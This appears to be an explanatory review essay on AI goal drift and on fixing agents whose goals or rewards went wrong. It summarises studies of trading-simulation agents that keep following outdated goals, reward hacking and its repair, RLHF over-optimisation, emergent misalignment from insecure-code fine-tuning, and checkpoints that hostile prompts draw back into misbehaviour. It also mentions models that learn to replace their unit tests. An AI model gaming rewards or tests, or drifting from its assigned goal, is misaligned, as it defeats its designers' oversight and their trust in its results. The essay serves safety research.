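Language-model agents sometimes depart from their goal even when nobody changes it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a fund, and each step covers one financial quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, sets a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund holds. Some of the available stocks suit that goal and the rest suit making money, so the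 agent's trades show which goal it is following.

In the goal-switching version, the agent must first pursue profit as a temporary step towards its real goal. It has to use a tool to check whether the fund's assets have passed a threshold, such as $5 billion, and once they have, it must spend the last 10 steps cutting emissions. The researchers made sure that more than 95 per cent of the portfolio was in the profitable stocks when the goal switched, and instructed the agent to sell its high-emission stocks afterwards.

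They scored two kinds of failure. Let $\phi$ be the share of its available money that the agent invests in stocks that suit its real goal, and $\psi$ the share of its final portfolio that remains in the wrong stocks. The subscript $e$ marks the run under test and $b$ a baseline run with no temporary goal and no outside pressure. The scores are

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b),$$

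where 0 means no drift and 1 the most possible.

Suppose an agent puts 90 per cent of its money into low-emission stocks after the switch, as it did in the baseline, so its score for actions is 0. But it never sells its old oil shares, which make up 40 per cent of the portfolio at the end, compared with 5 per cent in the baseline, so its score for inaction is 0.35. The agent follows the right goal in every new decision but doesn't undo the results of the old goal.

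(A run that beats its baseline counts as 0, not as a negative number. Chance differences between runs will therefore push the average a little above zero even for an agent that doesn't drift.)

All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through actions in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. It drifted only slightly through inaction. Inaction was the more common failure in every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones when the temporary phase was longer.

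To test whether length alone explained why a longer first phase made the switch harder, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message that repeated a single token. The models then drifted much less in nearly every case. Next they kept the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The models drifted more as the number of these strings grew, apparently because they copied the nonsense instead of using their tools. This suggests that a long record of the agent's own behaviour makes it harder for the agent to follow a new goal, much as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected of the models that overshot their targets. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

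### Reversing the goal

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test a more abrupt change of goal. The agent maximised profit for 15 steps. They then rewrote the system prompt to ask for minimum emissions, without a message pointing out the change, and ran 10 more steps. Throughout, the agent received news items and emails from stakeholders with arguments against its current goal.

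Their drift score describes where the money is at step $t$:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts invested in stocks that do and do not suit the goal. Unlike the cumulative score for actions, it can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. A run counted as a successful reversal if drift from the old profit goal averaged more than 0.8 over the last 10 steps.

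The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched reliably and immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting, but consistently failed to when it could not. Qwen3-235B also consistently failed to switch. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely. The models that failed may not have detected the change in the prompt, or they may have detected it and still pursued the original goal. These two problems need different remedies, and the test does not distinguish between them.

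A model that switches goals easily is not necessarily safer, because anyone in the conversation could redirect it, not just its designers. In another test, Menon and colleagues left profit as the goal in the system prompt and added a user message asking for lower emissions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user.

The problem of old holdings reappeared when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had played a 32-step temporary phase and the 10 steps after it. Most recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks left over from the old goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps.

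Unclear instructions explain part of this. In a related test, the researchers explicitly told the agent to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5 mini, which had followed the goal imperfectly, then followed it consistently, but most other models improved little or not at all. Models also recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order, perhaps because reordering a queue is simpler than unwinding a portfolio.

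### Tests of newer models

These models are now old. All four in the 2025 study date from 2024, and the newest in the reversal test, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025. They are several generations older than the GPT-6.2 and Claude 5.2 models in Gray Swan's cheating benchmark. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

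Agents still have trouble in more recent tests where users change their minds. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted six models in the middle of long tasks on simulated websites to add, revise or withdraw a requirement. Even capable agents often carried on with assumptions that no longer held, or gave answers that did not fit the new request. *DynaRev* (October 2026) sends the revision when the agent reaches a particular milestone in the task, and found that agents often met only part of the revised requirements. Earlier tests often sent the revision after a fixed fraction of the run, when two agents could be at quite different stages.

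*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project from the April one, despite having nearly the same title. It turned tasks with automatic graders into conversations in which the user's wishes change before the agent acts. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations included more withdrawn or outdated information. Taken together, the eight models gave fully correct solutions significantly less often than when they received the same final task in one message. A system that wrote out the current requirements before answering raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467 on one set of tasks. Restating the goal clearly therefore helps, as it did for GPT-5 mini, but outdated requests still cause errors.

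These tests measure whether an agent completes the changed task, not whether it would keep to a new goal for a long time. The reversal test has a similar limit, since it ended after 10 steps. Instructions also cannot remove what a model learned in training, so a model that has learned to replace its unit tests still has that habit in its weights when the next conversation starts.

### Repairing the reward

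Designers usually repair a faulty reward by hand. They train an agent, see what it does, edit the reward and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated this process. They keep the original proxy $\hat r$ and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s, a, s') = \hat r(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s'),$$

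where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy. The correction then adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far.

A comparison does not settle which reward is wrong. If a person prefers the boat that stays on the course, with a proxy reward of 4, to the boat that turns into the lagoon, with 5, the correction could raise the first score or lower the second. The researchers reasoned that most hacks come from proxies that pay too much for bad behaviour, so their method prefers to lower scores. It minimises

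$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked correctly}}\!\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{misranked}}\!\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right].$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to a run $\tau$, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts people's choices. The second term discourages changes where the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly. The third discourages raising the preferred run's score but puts no penalty on lowering the other run's score. In the boat example, a correction of −3 to the lagoon lowers its score to 2, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the course rises from 27 to 88 per cent. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over the rounds, so the method can eventually raise scores if the comparisons require it.

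The researchers ran their tests on the pandemic, traffic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used to test their penalty. A program used the true reward to simulate the human comparisons. On all four tasks, the final policy beat the reference policy and did at least as well as the competing methods. When the researchers replaced their loss with the standard one, performance was lower and less stable, because the repaired reward began to overvalue poor actions that the reference policy had taken.

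They also trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the pandemic and traffic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The pandemic repair corrected real reward hacking, since agents trained on the original proxy, which ignored political costs, had kept heavy restrictions in place even when infections were low.

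The cause is unclear. Unlike the usual faulty reward, the insulin proxy scores good treatment too low, because good treatment costs more. A method that tends to lower scores may correct this kind of error less thoroughly, but the method still beat its competitors on the insulin task.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the comparisons are noiseless and cover every run the two policies might produce, and that the agent reaches the best possible policy for each repaired reward. Real training stops before the agent reaches that policy, so an agent that trains for longer can still find behaviour that nobody has compared.

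### Starting from an over-optimised policy

A corrected reward may also come too late. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter language model in four rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between the answers in each pair, and a new, small reward model was trained on those choices. The policy then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

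New reward models helped a lot when each round restarted from the original model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar divergences. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Some over-optimisation still remained, and most versions improved little after the third round.

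The researchers then varied where each round began.

| Starting point for each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model | Improved each round, with the least over-optimisation |
| The latest policy | Over-optimised again in the second round; average gold score never above zero in the third and fourth |
| Weights partway between the latest policy and its own starting point | Improved on average, but badly over-optimised runs did not recover |

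Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in the second row to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become less varied after long training. Poor comparisons were not the cause, because runs that collected comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round.

After 30 updates on the old reward, the boat's chance of staying on the course is about 1 in 11 billion. In the idealised model, 30 updates on the corrected reward still undo this. But a real agent learns only from what it tries, and it would almost certainly never try the course again, so it wouldn't discover that the course now earns more reward. If every run in a group goes into the lagoon and earns the same reward, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

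Continuing from the latest policy can work. Reference resets do this, and they worked well for Ackermann and colleagues, whose reward model had become more accurate on the policy's own answers before each reset. In Wolf's experiment, larger reward models also made the averaged starting point more competitive, probably in part because the policies had over-optimised less.

### What remains of earlier training

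How much good training does it take to cancel a given amount of bad training? Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an exact answer for a very simple learner. It repeatedly meets a situation in which it can either complete a task or keep to a rule, and it counts which choice its environment rewarded. If breaking the rule paid off $n$ times and keeping it paid off $m$ times, the learner breaks it with probability

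$$\frac{1 + n}{2 + n + m}.$$

Suppose the learner starts with 14 occasions on which only breaking the rule paid.

| Later occasions that reward keeping the rule | Chance of breaking it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 14 | 50% |
| 139 | 10% |
| 1,484 | 1% |

An equal amount of good experience brings the learner back to even odds, but making violations rare takes about a hundred times as much.

Small neural networks behaved similarly if they kept retraining on their whole history. They first trained in an environment that rewarded only the task, for about 14 exposures to each situation, and then for about 139 exposures in one where simulated human judgements decided the rewards. The early training still had an effect at the end. The network that learned to predict the rewards and had full access to its history broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time in situations where the simulated judgements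 never rewarded doing so.

A similar network that learned only from its newest observation was breaking the rule less than 10 per cent of the time within about 30 steps, but it lost good behaviour just as easily. When the human environment came first, this network broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after an average of 3.5 exposures per situation to the task-only environment. The network with full access to its history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after 21 exposures.

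Memory therefore preserves whatever the agent learned first, good or bad. In these networks, goals that changed quickly were also easy to change back. The protection from memory is also weaker than it looks, because rare failures begin long before the usual behaviour changes. After 100 occasions that rewarded keeping the rule, the counting learner needs 100 that reward breaking it before it breaks the rule half the time. But after 12 of these, it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once.

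Brennan and colleagues do not claim that large language models work this way. PPO and GRPO learn mainly from fresh samples, so they are more like the network without a memory, and by that comparison a corrected reward should change their behaviour quickly. But Wolf's language models also learned from fresh samples, and some of them failed to change. An agent may fail to change either because it keeps training on old experience or because it no longer produces new experience to learn from.

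### Correcting the examples

Designers can overcome a lack of varied behaviour by showing the model good answers directly. The best-known evidence that this works comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This further training, usually on a fairly small set of examples, is called fine-tuning.

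In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it became misaligned in this way, and then trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not quite returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

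These models had imitated bad examples rather than over-optimised a reward, and nothing in the experiment required them to search for high-scoring behaviour. Their recovery is therefore weak evidence that an agent could recover after thousands of updates spent refining a reward hack.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a recovery lasts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also tried starting with safe advice and alternating in the same way. They had 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and an AI judge rated them.

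About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This was not good evidence of lasting stability, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to match, the second round misaligned the model again. They write in the abstract that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared.

The researchers studied only one model, mainly on one kind of advice, but the result still undermines any claim that a few good examples fix a model permanently. The earlier GPT-4o result may still be valid as a measure of how quickly answers can change. That experiment did not include a second round of bad examples, so it could not have shown whether the change would last.

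### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Designers can go back to a saved copy instead of repairing a damaged policy, provided the copy is good and already has most of the skill they want. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such copies in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds, and saved a checkpoint every few steps. For each run that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code.

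In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36 and kept 93 per cent of the skill on average. The skill was writing insecure code, which stands in for whatever a designer wants the model to learn. Five runs kept more than 90 per cent, but one run of Qwen3-235B kept only 75 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B kept 87 per cent.

Other kinds of harm were harder to prevent without losing the skill. Training on insecure code made models less truthful in 13 runs. Stopping early prevented this in 11 of them with almost no loss of the skill. In the other two, truthfulness fell as soon as the model began to learn, so the last safe checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had only 6 per cent of the skill, and that of Llama-3.1-70B had none.

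Misalignment was even harder to avoid when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task, and no checkpoint was both safe and at least 90 per cent skilled. This is unsurprising, because giving patients dangerous advice is much of what the misalignment test measures. For the same reason, an earlier checkpoint will not help much when harmful behaviour directly increases the proxy reward.

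Schreiber and Goldstein also used hostile prompts to try to make the earlier checkpoints misbehave. DeepSeek-V3.1's early checkpoint misbehaved about as much as a version trained on secure code, while Qwen3-235B's early checkpoint behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model. A checkpoint can therefore pass an ordinary test even when hostile prompts can easily bring out much of the bad behaviour.

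To choose the checkpoint, designers also need to measure the true objective, or a good substitute, at every saved step. Returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't change the goal, so if they resume the same training, the agent is likely to develop the same behaviour again. They have to stop training there or change something else. Outsiders cannot save GPT-4o partway through training, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 3 per cent of the usual value. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill.

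### Editing the weights

If a network stored its goal in one place, designers could replace the goal and leave the agent's abilities intact. Researchers looked for such a place in an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent had trained for a billion steps and earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters.

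They first searched the network's internal activations for signs of the current goal. Simple classifiers could predict the goal from the activations, but classifiers given only the game's own description of the scene did just as well, so this was not evidence that the network stored the goal separately. Changing the activations along the directions the classifiers had learned also failed to redirect the agent.

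Copying weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and copied some of the changed parameters into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 parameters, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned version's average performance on the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

This small edit changed the agent's behaviour dramatically, but it does not amount to finding a goal and rewriting it. The parameters for each new goal came from a copy of the agent fine-tuned for that goal, so the method still requires retraining. The researchers concluded that they had probably strengthened particular reflexes, such as collecting coal when coal is nearby, and had found no general planning ability that they could direct at any target. That falls short of the retargetability Flint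 had in mind. The experiment also scored the agent without training it further after the transplant. If changing a few hundred parameters can redirect an agent, more training on the old reward might well redirect it back.

### Which changes lasted

Researchers can show that an agent's goal has switched by observing the agent soon after the change. To show that the new goal is stable, they have to keep training the agent, run it for much longer or disturb it.

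| Experiment | Over-optimised on a reward first? | Test after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reversal, Menon and colleagues | No | 10 steps under contrary pressure | Immediate switch in most models |
| Repaired rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | The original proxy led to hacking | Longer training on the repaired reward | Lasted in two tasks, not in insulin |
| New reward models, Wolf and colleagues | Yes | Further rounds of training | Lasting gains from the original model, no recovery from the latest policy |
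| Toy networks, Brennan and colleagues | No | Long training in the opposite environment | Early training persisted only with full replay |
| Safe advice, Rao and colleagues | No | A second round of bad advice | Did not last once answer lengths matched |
| Earlier checkpoints, Schreiber and Goldstein | No | Hostile prompts | Held in one model, failed in another |
| Transplanted weights in Craftax | No | 1,000 episodes on the new reward | Immediate switch |

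The pandemic and traffic results are the best evidence here of good behaviour that lasts under continued training. They mainly show that a repaired reward can be safe to train on, and are weaker evidence that an agent that has thoroughly learned to exploit a flawed reward will stop doing so once the reward changes.

Of these experiments, Wolf's comes closest to over-optimising an agent, then changing its goal, then testing whether the new behaviour is stable. The policy over-optimised one reward model and then trained on another, while the researchers tracked its gold score throughout. But the second reward model was a better estimate of the same objective, so the designers' aim never changed. The researchers also didn't test whether the policies that improved would return to good behaviour after being disturbed. The results were still discouraging for policies that continued training from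 where they were. Their average gold score was zero or lower in both of the last two rounds, below any positive minimum that designers might set.
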